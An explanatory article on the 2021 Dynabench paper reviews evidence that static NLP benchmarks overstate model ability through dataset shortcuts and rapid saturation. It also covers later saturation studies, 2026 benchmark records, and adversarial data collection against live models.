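# "Dynabench: Rethinking Benchmarking in NLP" (2021) and its case against static benchmarks

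## The paper's argument and the tests that exposed shortcuts

A benchmark in machine learning is a task, defined by a dataset and a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare models. Most benchmarks in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text, are static, meaning that their test examples are collected once and never changed. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) argued that static benchmarks no longer accurately measured what language models can do. It proposed dynamic benchmarks, to which people add examples in rounds, choosing them in response to current models.

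"Dynabench: Rethinking Benchmarking in NLP" appeared in June 2021 at NAACL, the conference of the North American Chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Eight of its 19 authors worked at Facebook AI Research, and the others worked at universities and institutes in the United States, Britain and Canada, including Stanford and University College London. Facebook had launched the platform, also named Dynabench, in September 2020 with a post, Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020), which made the same case to a wider audience.

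### Basic terms

Researchers usually build a benchmark by gathering one pool of examples and splitting it in two. Developers train their models on the larger part and score them on the rest, called the test set. Because both parts come from the same source, any habits of the people who wrote the examples appear in both. A model can then get answers right through a shortcut, a pattern in the dataset that lets it predict the right answer without having the skill being tested.

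Two tasks recur in this debate, natural language inference (NLI) and question answering. In NLI, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction), or does neither (neutral). The two largest NLI datasets of the period were SNLI, with about 550,000 pairs, and MultiNLI, with about 425,000. For both, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. The question answering task follows the format of SQuAD, a 2016 dataset of 107,785 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, in which every answer is a stretch of text from the paragraph. The usual score is F1, which measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one from 0 to 100.

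GLUE (2018) and its successor SuperGLUE (2019) each combine several language tasks into one benchmark. GLUE's creators thought the methods of the day could not solve it. Models passed the human score on GLUE in about a year.

### The chain of argument

Kiela and colleagues do not number their steps, but the case runs roughly like this:

1. On new benchmarks the best models reach the measured human score within a few years, where this used to take decades.
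2. The same models fail simple tests and falter in practical use.
3. Benchmark scores therefore overstate what the models can do.
4. Researchers should therefore evaluate models dynamically, with people writing new test examples against live models over many rounds.

"Dynabench: Rethinking Benchmarking in NLP" argues that models quickly reach high scores on static benchmarks but still fail on simple challenge examples. It supports the first claim with a plot of leaderboard scores and the second with a long list of earlier experiments, most of them by other groups.

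Even if static benchmark scores overstate ability, that alone does not justify switching to dynamic benchmarks. The field could instead clean its static test sets, publish a challenge set (a test set built to probe one suspected weakness) beside each of them, or write a harder static benchmark every year or two, as it did with SuperGLUE. The case for dynamic benchmarks requires evidence that examples written against a live model measure models better, or train better ones. Kiela and colleagues are fairly open about this, and call the faster progress they expect a "guiding hypothesis". In its bolder launch post, Meta AI described the platform as a scientific experiment but also asserted that the process "cannot saturate".

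The recommendation also depends on a judgement about what is worth measuring. A benchmark score measures how a model does on average. Kiela and colleagues hold that the average case is "much less interesting" than the worst case, because the worst case matters when a system deals with people in a critical setting. Someone who wants to know how a model handles ordinary requests could accept every experiment described below and still want an average score.

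### Classifiers that receive half the input

A simple way to find a shortcut is to delete the part of the input that the task supposedly depends on. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained fastText, a simple classifier that uses only which words and word pairs occur, on the hypotheses alone. With no premise to infer from, the classifier should do no better than always choosing the most common label, which is right on 34.3% of SNLI's test set. The classifier got 67.0%. On MultiNLI it got 53.9%, against 35.4% for the most common label.

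SNLI hypotheses can contain clues to their labels. For the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock," a worker wrote the entailment "There are at least three people on a loading dock." The neutral hypothesis says the woman is selling sticks "to help provide for her family", and the contradiction says she "is not taking money for any of her sticks". The clues are a vague count in the first, an added purpose in the second and a negation in the third. Workers had to write three sentences per premise and seem to have fallen into such habits, which the instructions may have encouraged. SNLI's own worked example changed dogs to "animals outdoors" for entailment and added "to catch a stick" for neutral. Length is also a clue, since about half of all SNLI hypotheses of 12 words or more are neutral.

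Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten NLI datasets with a stronger neural classifier. It beat always guessing the most common label on six of them, scoring 69.0% on SNLI, and did no better on the other four. On one dataset it also beat the best published result from models that had both sentences (86.6% against 80.6%). The largest gains came on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two datasets whose hypotheses crowd workers wrote on request, but Poliak and colleagues found no general rule linking how a dataset was made to the size of the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers limited to the hypothesis also score highly on three NLI datasets written by language models instead of crowd workers.

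These results show that a shortcut exists, but not that a model given both sentences uses it. To test that, Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test set into "Easy" items, which their classifier had got right, and "Hard" items, which it had got wrong, and ran three full NLI models on each part. The best model scored 93.4% on Easy and 72.7% on Hard. The 20-point gap suggests that the models did rely on the cues, but it probably exaggerates how much. The Hard items are by construction those where the cues point to the wrong label, so using the cues there lowers a model's score rather than merely failing to raise it. The 72.7% score is also still about twice what guessing would achieve, and a model that ignored the premise could not have reached it.

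### Word-overlap traps

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tested whether models trained on MultiNLI judge entailment by checking for shared words and ignoring their order. A model could do well that way, because when a hypothesis in the training data uses only words from the premise, the premise usually entails it (2,158 pairs, against 261 where it doesn't). The paper's test set, HANS, contains 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. It targets three versions of the rule that shared words mean entailment, and for each version, half the pairs follow the rule and half break it. The figures below are for BERT, a 2018 Google model then among the strongest available, after training on MultiNLI.

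| Rule a model might follow | Pair on which the rule fails | Accuracy where the rule is right | Accuracy where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hypothesis made of the premise's words follows from it | "The doctor was paid by the actor." / "The doctor paid the actor." | 95% | 16% |
| Any unbroken run of words in the premise follows from it | "The doctor near the actor danced." / "The actor danced." | 99% | 4% |
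| Any complete grammatical unit in the premise follows from it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." / "The artist slept." | 98% | 16% |

Random guessing would score 50% in every cell. The same model scored 84% on MultiNLI's ordinary test, but 0% on pairs that simply swap subject and object, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor." The three other models in the study did about as badly or worse on most of the traps.

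People's errors do not follow this pattern. Crowd workers averaged 76% on HANS, with almost the same accuracy when the rule gave the right answer (75%) as when it gave the wrong one (77%). Three linguists averaged 97%. The crowd average is a little inflated because McCoy and colleagues excluded 105 of 200 participants for missing simple control questions.

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 new HANS-style pairs to MultiNLI's training data, an increase of about 8%, and retrained BERT, which scored 100% in all six cells with no loss on MultiNLI. So the fault lay largely in the training data, and a static addition to that data fixed it. The fix only partly carried over to other kinds of sentences, however. When they withheld some sentence types from the added data, BERT handled a few of the missing types well and got 0% on others. In an outside dataset, accuracy on the trap cases rose from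 28% to 73% for short comparative sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. A static fix like this depends on someone having already thought of the weakness, so a live procedure is attractive because it might find weaknesses nobody has listed.

### Distracting sentences

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, attacked SQuAD models by adding one sentence to the end of the paragraph. A program replaced the question's names and numbers with similar ones and its adjectives with antonyms, invented an answer of the right type, and combined the two into a statement. Crowd workers then corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that contradicted the true answer.

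In one case, the model is given a paragraph in which John Elway wins Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. Asked which quarterback was 38 in that game, it correctly answers Elway. Jia and Liang then append "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", and the model answers Jeff Dean instead. The added sentence is irrelevant to the question but contains some of the same words and some similar ones.

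The average F1 score across sixteen published models fell from 75.4 to 36.4 in a worst-case test, which tries up to five distractors per question and keeps the one that lowers the model's score most. Human scores also fell on this version, from 92.6 to 79.5, mostly because people had up to five chances to make a mistake on each question. Using a single randomly chosen distractor makes the comparison fairer. People then scored 89.2, a loss of 3.4 points, while the sixteen models averaged 46.6, a loss of almost 29. Jia and Liang lowered the average for four models to 6.7 by adding strings of arbitrary words, which they chose by repeatedly querying the model.

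### What such tests leave open

All of these failures were found in particular models that are now old. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, complained that researchers kept citing Jia and Liang as if the result held for current systems, when every system Jia and Liang tested predated the large-scale pretraining that BERT made standard. The 2017 system that did best on ordinary SQuAD questions scored 39 F1 under the worst-case distractors. XLNet-Base, a 2019 model, scored 69, which halves the error. The Dynabench paper is open to the same complaint because it cites Jia and Liang in the present tense, as a fact about question answering models in general.

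A challenge set also tests only the kinds of cases where its makers expected models to fail. It doesn't measure how often such cases arise in use, so it gives no estimate of how far the ordinary score is off. Kiela and colleagues acknowledge two further faults. Two training runs of the same model can score similarly on the main benchmark but very differently on a challenge set, and many challenge sets are too small to distinguish real differences between models from noise. They conclude that challenge sets are useful but insufficient, which supports looking for a better method but doesn't yet show that dynamic collection is one.

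A benchmark can still be used to compare models when its scores are far too high, provided they are too high for all models alike. The best-known test of this comes from computer vision. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test sets of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had been reusing for almost a decade. They drew new images from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

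They split the change in a model's error L between the old test set S and the new one S′ into three parts, where D and D′ stand for the whole populations of images from which the two sets come:

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

The first bracket is the effect of years of tuning on the same test images, the second is any difference in difficulty between the two populations, and the third is sampling luck. With 10,000 images, luck shifts accuracy by about one point either way, which is too little to explain the drop. To separate the other two, Recht and colleagues compared older and newer models. Newer models have had more opportunity to adapt to the old test set, so if tuning had caused the drop, their gains should be smaller on the new images. Instead, their gains were slightly larger on ImageNet, where new accuracy was close to 1.11 times the old accuracy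 minus 20.2 points. The ranking hardly changed, with the top model falling to third place and AlexNet, a network from 2012, staying 64th.

Harder images were the more likely cause. When the team kept only the images that annotators had most consistently picked for a class, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test set. When they matched the original's consistency instead, it was 11.8 points lower. All the images were correctly labelled. A choice about data cleaning therefore changed accuracy by about 14 points, which is a good reason not to take "human-level accuracy" literally. In that respect the study supports the Dynabench complaint about scores, but it doesn't support the idea that static test sets mislead people about which model is better.

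Miller, Krauth and colleagues did the same for language in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020), testing over 100 SQuAD models. On newly written questions about Wikipedia, F1 scores differed from the old ones by 1.5 points on average, and the researchers found no sign of overfitting to the test set. Then they changed only the source of the text. Model scores fell by 3.8 points on New York Times articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews. The researchers also answered the questions themselves, after practice, and their scores fell by 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0. For every source, the models' old and new scores lay close to a straight line, so models that did better on SQuAD generally did better on the new text too. This is stronger evidence that scores overstate ability than any of the trap tests, because nobody designed the Reddit questions to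 cause errors.

Rebuilding a test set by the same procedure doesn't expose shortcuts, though. A new SNLI made that way would contain the same kinds of negations and purpose clauses as the old one, so a model that relied on them would score just as well. Recht and colleagues therefore ruled out only one way in which a score can mislead.

### Shortcuts in recent benchmarks

The 2018 test is easy to adapt to the multiple-choice questions that many language model benchmarks now use. Models still do far better than chance when the question is deleted and only the answer options are left. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that three models all picked the right option without the question text on 405 of the 1,273 questions (31.8%) in WMDP-Bio, which covers hazardous biology. On MMMU-Pro, which asks about images and offers ten options, *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*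 (2025) reports 51% accuracy with neither the image nor the question. Some of the patterns that give away the answer are crude. In CV-Bench questions that ask which of two objects is closer, *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) found that books were the right answer in 60 of the 64 cases where they appear, and a bookcase in none of 42.

However, a model can answer correctly from the options alone without using a shortcut. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, give the example of a question whose options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink, which is a shortcut, or it might infer that the question is about recycling and answer that question. To tell these apart, they had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet answer from the options alone and guess the missing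 question. They counted a shortcut only when the answer was right and the guessed question was wrong.

Under the stricter count, the share of suspect items on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, fell from 83% to 6%. The share was 12% on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, and 31% on HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the most likely continuation of a short text. These shares are approximate because a language model compared the questions, and its judgments matched those of human judges 82% of the time.

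Balepur and colleagues also gave ten models the complete questions. If the models were relying on shortcuts, the suspect items should have been easier. Averaged over the twelve benchmarks, accuracy was 73% on the suspect items and 77% on the others. There were exceptions, such as the graduate-level set SuperGPQA, where accuracy was six points higher on the suspect items. This is decent evidence that strong models of 2025 mostly did not need the shortcuts that remained, a change from the NLI models of 2018.

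Removing the suspect items did not change the ranking of the ten models, but this is a weak test because no model's score moved by more than half a point. Removing every item with two or more writing errors had a larger effect, moving some models by two places. *LongSocialBench* (2026), a benchmark about online discussion threads, includes a tougher check in which 18 models wrote their own answers instead of choosing from options. Accuracy fell by 7.6 points, and the ranking stayed almost the same. Some of that drop may be unrelated to shortcuts, because producing an answer is harder than recognising one.

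## Leaderboard records of how fast benchmarks saturate

Kiela and colleagues argue against static benchmarks because models can exploit shortcuts in them and because the benchmarks saturate quickly. They support the second claim with a single plot, Figure 1, which *Science* and others later used to illustrate progress in AI. It tracks human-level saturation, the point at which the best model reaches the measured human score.

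### The plot and its formula

Figure 1 covers six benchmarks: MNIST (handwritten digits), Switchboard (transcribing recorded conversations), ImageNet, SQuAD 1.1, SQuAD 2.0 (which adds questions that the paragraph does not answer) and GLUE. Every curve starts at −1 and crosses 0 when the best model equals the human score. The formula appeared in 2023, when Kiela and three colleagues published an update, *Plotting Progress in AI*, on the website of Contextual AI, Kiela's company:

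plotted value = (X − Human) / |Start − Human|

X is a model's score, and Start is the best baseline in the paper that introduced the benchmark.

In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) give average GLUE scores of 70.0 at launch, 83.9 on 24 May 2019, and 87.1 for people. The gap between the launch and human scores, against which progress is measured, is therefore 17.1 points.

| | GLUE score | Calculation | Plotted value |
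|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 70.0 | −17.1 / 17.1 | −1 |
| May 2019 | 83.9 | −3.2 / 17.1 | −0.19 |
| Human | 87.1 | 0 / 17.1 | 0 |

In about a year, models had closed four fifths of the distance.

The formula assumes that higher scores are better, but speech researchers usually report Switchboard results as a word error rate, where lower is better. If the first system got 10% of words wrong and people got 5%, the formula would put the starting point at +1, above the human line. Anyone redrawing the plot has to flip the sign for such benchmarks or convert errors to accuracy, a step the 2023 explanation leaves out.

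### What the curves depend on

The steepness of a curve depends on how good the first baseline was. If GLUE's first baseline had been 80 instead of 70, the same model's May 2019 score on the same test would be −0.45 rather than −0.19. A weak first baseline makes early progress look fast, because some of the gain only matches what a better system could already have scored at the time.

The point at which a curve crosses zero depends on the human score, not the baseline, and the human score is less certain than the plot suggests. Nangia and Bowman called their 87.1 a conservative estimate because it came from non-experts who learned each task from short instructions and 20 examples. Trained experts would presumably have scored higher, and models would have passed them later.

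SuperGLUE's human scores err partly in the other direction. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) found that they come from several incompatible procedures. One task's score is an average across individual people, while another's is based on a majority vote of four native speakers on 166 items. For the tasks it measured itself, *SuperGLUE* (2019) reports in its appendix that it used a vote of five crowd workers who had done at least as well as the median worker in training. If five people each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. Real people tend to miss the same items, so the true gain is smaller, but a model that matches the vote has still beaten most of the voters. SuperGLUE's own estimates also rest on 100 items per task, which at 90% accuracy means a standard error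 of three points.

Even the choice of average can change whether models rank above people. On the GLUE leaderboard that *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) examined, people ranked 16th by the ordinary mean of the task scores, but first by the geometric or harmonic mean, both of which penalise a very low score on any one task. The models had overtaken people on average while remaining much worse on at least one task. This is a reason to doubt that they were "superhuman", but not that scores rose quickly.

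The slow curves are for MNIST and Switchboard, which test image and speech recognition, and the fastest are for text benchmarks from 2016 or later. Six curves are too few to separate the effects of the date, the kind of task, and large-scale pretraining, which arrived soon after the text benchmarks were released. The choice of benchmarks may also favor those that saturate, because the caption calls the six "popular" and researchers may be less inclined to keep using a benchmark on which nobody makes progress.

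### The 2023 update and its reuse

In their update, Kiela's team called the original plot "hopelessly outdated" and added newer language model benchmarks. Models had reached the human score on SuperGLUE even faster than on GLUE. They had come close on several harder successors, and the team considered HellaSwag basically solved. Scores had risen less on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of tasks picked because earlier models did badly on them.

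The newer curves were slightly less steep. The authors attribute this to a change in how researchers test models. Models tested on the older benchmarks had usually trained on thousands of task examples, whereas those tested on the newer ones often saw only a few examples in the prompt, or none. Flatter curves under these harder conditions aren't evidence of slower progress, and putting both groups on one plot compares results from different test conditions.

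Our World in Data's *Test scores of the AI relative to human performance* (2024) reuses the updated figures for twelve benchmarks, on a scale of −100 to 0 instead of −1 to 0. It also labels the tests by ability, so GLUE becomes "Language understanding", HellaSwag "Predictive reasoning" and BIG-Bench Hard "Complex reasoning". These labels are easier for a general reader, but they imply that a GLUE score measures how well a model understands language, which the 2021 paper disputes.

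### Larger samples

A dozen famous benchmarks may not be typical. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers 3,765 vision and language benchmarks from Papers With Code, a public database. About half had results there from fewer than three points in time. The researchers kept only series of record scores with at least five entries spread over at least a year. This left 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks, some of which report several metrics. An algorithm then grouped the curves by shape. It classed 460 (43%) as rising steadily, 378 (35%) as rising early and then flattening, and 241 (22%) as staying flat for a long time before a late jump.

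So the early plateau is common but not the usual case. The comparison with Figure 1 is loose, however, because Ott and colleagues scaled each curve to its own lowest and highest values and did not use human scores. A steadily rising curve may have passed the human level long ago, and a flat one may reflect a technical obstacle or a loss of interest. Their filter also dropped benchmarks that researchers abandoned within a year, and they estimated from a sample of citing papers that their database held only about a third of all record results.

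Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks and used "saturation" in a different sense, to mean that the top models' scores can no longer be told apart statistically. A benchmark can easily be saturated in one sense but not the other, because models can all beat the human score and still differ clearly from one another, or have similar scores well below it. The statistical sense matters more to someone choosing between models, and it needs no human baseline.

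Their index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

SE = √[ s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m ]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the gap, m is the effective number of test items, and S ranges from 0 (well separated) to 1 (indistinguishable). Akhtar and colleagues set m to the square root of the actual number of items so that a few very large test sets would not dominate the results.

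On a benchmark of 10,000 items where the best model scores 0.90 and the fifth 0.88, m is 100, SE is 0.044, R is 0.45 and S is about 0.82, which counts as high saturation. If m is instead the full 10,000, the usual choice for a standard error, SE falls to 0.0044, R rises to 4.5 and S is practically zero. The choice of m therefore determines whether the same two-point gap is treated as noise or as a clear difference. MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems and one of the paper's examples of very high saturation, scores 0.92 on the published index but would score 0.14 if all 500 items were counted.

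When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of items, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation bands, from very low to very high. The order of the benchmarks changed much less (a rank correlation of 0.92). The index is therefore a reasonable guide to which benchmarks have lost more separation than others, but the count of benchmarks with high or very high saturation, 29 of 60, depends heavily on the number of items used. The paper's definition of saturation requires scores to be near the ceiling, but the index uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so the count may also include benchmarks on which models have stopped improving without solving them.

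The evidence that older benchmarks are more saturated is mixed. By this measure, 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over five years old, but the trend was not statistically significant. In a regression that included many properties, age and test set size were the most consistent predictors. The result for size is hard to interpret because a larger test set lowers the index by construction. The result for age is more informative, but it compares different benchmarks at one time instead of following each over time, and the older benchmarks may have been easier.

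Many researchers keep test answers private to prevent models from training on them. Akhtar and colleagues found no visible benefit from this, but only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, far too few to rule out a benefit. In their conference slides, *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), Akhtar and Reuel nevertheless list the value of private test sets among the myths they have debunked.

The researchers also remark that dynamic or adversarial collection makes a benchmark more resistant to saturation, and give Dynabench as their example. This gives Kiela and colleagues little support because it doesn't rest on a comparison. The researchers recorded who wrote each benchmark's items but not whether the writers worked against a live model, and they describe the observation as qualitative. Two regularly refreshed benchmarks in the sample were highly saturated despite the updates, with index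 scores of 0.99 for LiveBench and 0.77 for LiveCodeBench. Neither relies on people trying to fool a model, so their scores are evidence about refreshing a test but not much evidence about adversarial collection.

### Two records from 2026

Akhtar and colleagues named ARC-AGI, a series of abstract puzzles, among the benchmarks that had stayed unsaturated despite long exposure. That description was soon outdated. In November 2026, the leaderboard in ARC Prize's *Results* showed ten models tied at 98.5% on the first version of ARC-AGI.

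The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026. It puts a model into small, unfamiliar games without instructions, and the model has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people can solve every game. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that every leading model scored below 1% at launch. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%.

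Part of that rise comes from a change in the test setup. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes down. An adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the September model scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in the adapted one. With its reasoning effort set to "none", the model still scored 96.7% in the adapted setup. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that a widely shared comparison, 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra against 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, mixed the two setups.

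Comparing scores on the same setup is fairer, and those still rose sharply in six months. On the standard setup, the best score was under 1% in March, GPT-5.6 Sol got 7.8% in July, and GPT-6 Astra got 62.7% in September. The adapted results are legitimate too. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts general settings that any customer can use and rejects only those built for the benchmark. By that standard, the low July score partly reflected a setup that held the model back.

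FrontierMath Tier 4, launched in July 2025, consists of research-level mathematics problems that its owner, the research group Epoch AI, keeps almost entirely private. The best score that month was 6.3% (three of 48 problems), by OpenAI's o4-mini, according to Wolf (2025) in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*. GPT-5 Pro later solved six, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% in the first half of 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 98%, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

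The test changed during this period. In November 2025, Epoch AI increased the amount of text a model could process per problem tenfold, according to the change log in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. In June 2026, it released a corrected version after finding errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems across all tiers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 12 corrected problems and seven removed ones, leaving 43, two of which are public. OpenAI's 98% score is consistent with solving 40 of the 41 private problems.

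The repairs can explain only part of the rise in scores. If all 19 faulty problems were private and no model could have got any of them right, then o4-mini solved three of the 29 sound problems, about 10%, and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18, or 62%. On that extreme assumption, the repairs account for a good part of the last jump, but not for the whole rise from 10% to 98%. The faults in this static benchmark also made models look worse than they were, the opposite of the complaint about GLUE and SNLI.

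Leaked answers are another possible explanation, since OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 original private problems in Tier 4, along with their solutions. But Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not. Leakage would be expected to produce the opposite pattern, and the difference was not statistically significant. If GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 private problems that remained, it missed at most one of those OpenAI could not see.

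### A faulty test or a real gain

Scores can rise quickly because models have found a shortcut or because they have become much better at the task, and the curve alone can't show which. For GLUE, there was separate evidence of trouble, because one of its tasks, MultiNLI, contains hypotheses that give away the answer. For the 2026 benchmarks, the separate evidence points mostly to ability. On 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person who finished the level. In its notes, it recorded the rules of each game and planned several moves ahead, which is hard to explain by reliance on a superficial cue. AI systems have since resolved open problems in mathematics, whose answers could not have leaked from a test set.

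The gains have limits. ARC Prize notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world, and does not treat a perfect score as proof of general intelligence. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) contains 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026, and requires a computer-checked proof or refutation of each within a $300 budget. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%). Both solutions were new mathematics, and the other 66 problems left room for later models to improve. Both benchmarks are responses to saturation that use harder tests, without needing people to write examples against a live model.

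## Collecting test data against a live model

Dynabench responds to saturation by having people write test questions while a model answers them. The questions the model gets wrong become the new test. This method is called adversarial data collection, and the model people try to fool is called the target model. In standard data collection, which produced SNLI and MultiNLI, people write examples with no model responding.

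### One round, step by step

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, worked out the procedure before the platform existed. They ran three rounds of it on NLI, and the resulting dataset, ANLI, became the starting point for Dynabench's NLI task. One item from the second round went like this:

1. The organisers chose a target model. For this round they used several versions of RoBERTa, a 2019 successor to BERT, which they had trained on SNLI, MultiNLI, a fact-checking dataset and the data from round 1. A randomly picked version answered each time, so that workers would not exploit the quirks of a single model.
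2. A crowd worker received a passage and a label to aim for. The passage defined melee weapons as those used in hand-to-hand combat, in contrast with ranged weapons, and the label was contradiction.
3. The worker wrote a hypothesis to fit the label: "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat."
4. The model answered at once, and the worker saw the probability it gave each label. It chose entailment, so the worker had fooled it. After a correct answer, the worker would have tried again, up to ten times.
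5. Two other people labelled the pair. One chose contradiction and the other neutral, so a third person broke the tie in favour of contradiction.
6. The organisers built the round's test set from confirmed errors alone, while the training set also took in examples that the model had got right. They then trained a stronger model on the enlarged data and began the next round against it.

The neutral vote is understandable, since the passage doesn't quite say that a melee weapon works badly at a distance. Such cases seem uncommon. A linguist who reviewed 500 items from each round flagged 3 to 4% as ambiguous or debatable.

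The main measure is the validated model error rate (vMER), the number of model errors that other people confirm divided by the number of examples collected.

| ANLI round | Examples | Model errors before checking | vMER | Average tries per passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18,946 | 29.68% | 18.33% | 3.4 |
| 2 | 47,460 | 16.59% | 8.07% | 6.4 |
| 3 | 102,859 | 17.47% | 8.60% | 6.4 |

Checkers confirmed only about half of the apparent errors in rounds 2 and 3, so without checking, the procedure would produce a very noisy test. The rate rose slightly in round 3, probably because that round added new kinds of text, such as news, fiction and court transcripts. On Wikipedia passages alone, it fell again, to 6.92%. Nie and colleagues treat a falling rate as a sign of better models, as long as the annotators' quality and the passages' difficulty stay constant. After round 1, the organisers raised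 the pay and the number of tries allowed, which makes the first two rounds harder to compare.

### The first four tasks

Kiela and colleagues report these figures for the tasks with which the platform began:

| Task | Examples | vMER | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI | 170,294 | 33.24% | 4 |
| Question answering | 36,406 | 33.74% | 2 |
| Sentiment | 19,975 | 35.00% | 3 |
| Hate speech | 41,255 | 43.90% | 4 |

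The NLI task adds a fourth round to ANLI's three, with two models of different designs as targets. The question answering task keeps SQuAD's format, and the system counts an error when the model's answer shares too few words with the worker's. The sentiment task sorts texts into positive, negative and neutral. Some workers edited a sentence from a real review, while others wrote their own from scratch. The edited sentences were more linguistically diverse than those written from scratch.

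For hate speech, the organisers hired and trained analysts instead of using crowd workers. After the first round, the analysts also wrote variants of about half the entries, making small edits that reversed the correct label. The final model scored 94% on HateCheck, a suite of diagnostic tests from outside the collection process, and beat the models that HateCheck's creators had tried. This is a good result, but the model had also gained many thousands of training examples. There was no comparison model trained on the same amount of data from standard collection, so it's unclear from the score whether writing against a live model helped.

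Kiela and colleagues warn that the four rates are not necessarily comparable, because the interfaces and target models differ. The writers and the definition of an error also differ. A trained analyst who gets feedback is presumably better at fooling a model than a crowd worker, and a weak target is easier to fool. The 43.90% rate for hate speech is therefore not evidence that hate speech is harder for models than NLI.

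The 33.24% for NLI also can't be the rate for all 170,294 examples listed beside it in the table. ANLI's three rounds contain 169,265 of those examples, and their combined vMER is 9.52%. Even if every one of the remaining 1,029 examples were a confirmed error, the overall rate would be only about 10%. The same paper notes that crowd workers' verified success fell below 1 in 10 in ANLI's later rounds, which agrees with the 8.07% and 8.60% above.

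The 33.24% error rate printed for NLI may describe the fourth round alone. If 342 of that round's 1,029 examples were confirmed errors, the rate would be 33.24%, though a match that close would occur by chance about one time in ten. Kiela and colleagues say the "very high" rates on all four tasks clearly demonstrate that NLP is "far from solved". Whatever explains the mismatch, it weakens that use of the table, because the NLI rate over the whole dataset was about a third of the printed figure.

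### Cost, changing tests and free-text answers

Kiela and colleagues raise several objections to their own method, three of them practical, and the simplest is cost. According to figures they obtained from the datasets' creators, an SNLI example cost about $0.50 to write and validate, a MultiNLI example $0.64, and an ANLI example close to $1.00. They concede that the price will probably rise as models become harder to fool, but reply that adversarial datasets "may also last longer as benchmarks", which would justify the extra cost. At twice the price per example, a dataset of the same size has to stay useful for twice as long to cost the same per year.

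The dollar figure may also make the method look cheaper than it is. If the figure is an average over everything the ANLI workers wrote, each confirmed error cost about $10.50, and only confirmed errors can enter the test set. Nie and colleagues answer that the other examples are still useful for training, and that checking labels is a good idea in standard collection too.

Kiela and colleagues say the main hurdle to adoption is probably that results are hard to compare when the test keeps changing. They point to WMT, a machine translation competition with new test sets each year, where researchers accept that scores from different years aren't comparable. They also recommend testing models on every past round and on good static tests, perhaps giving older rounds less weight.

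A stronger answer is to run old models on new data. *Dynaboard*, by Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, describes a system for this, in which developers upload their models instead of reporting scores. This approach works well, but only for models that remain available. In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis reran the RoBERTa model that the ANLI team had released and came within about one point of its original score on each round (*Shortcuts or Memorisation?*).

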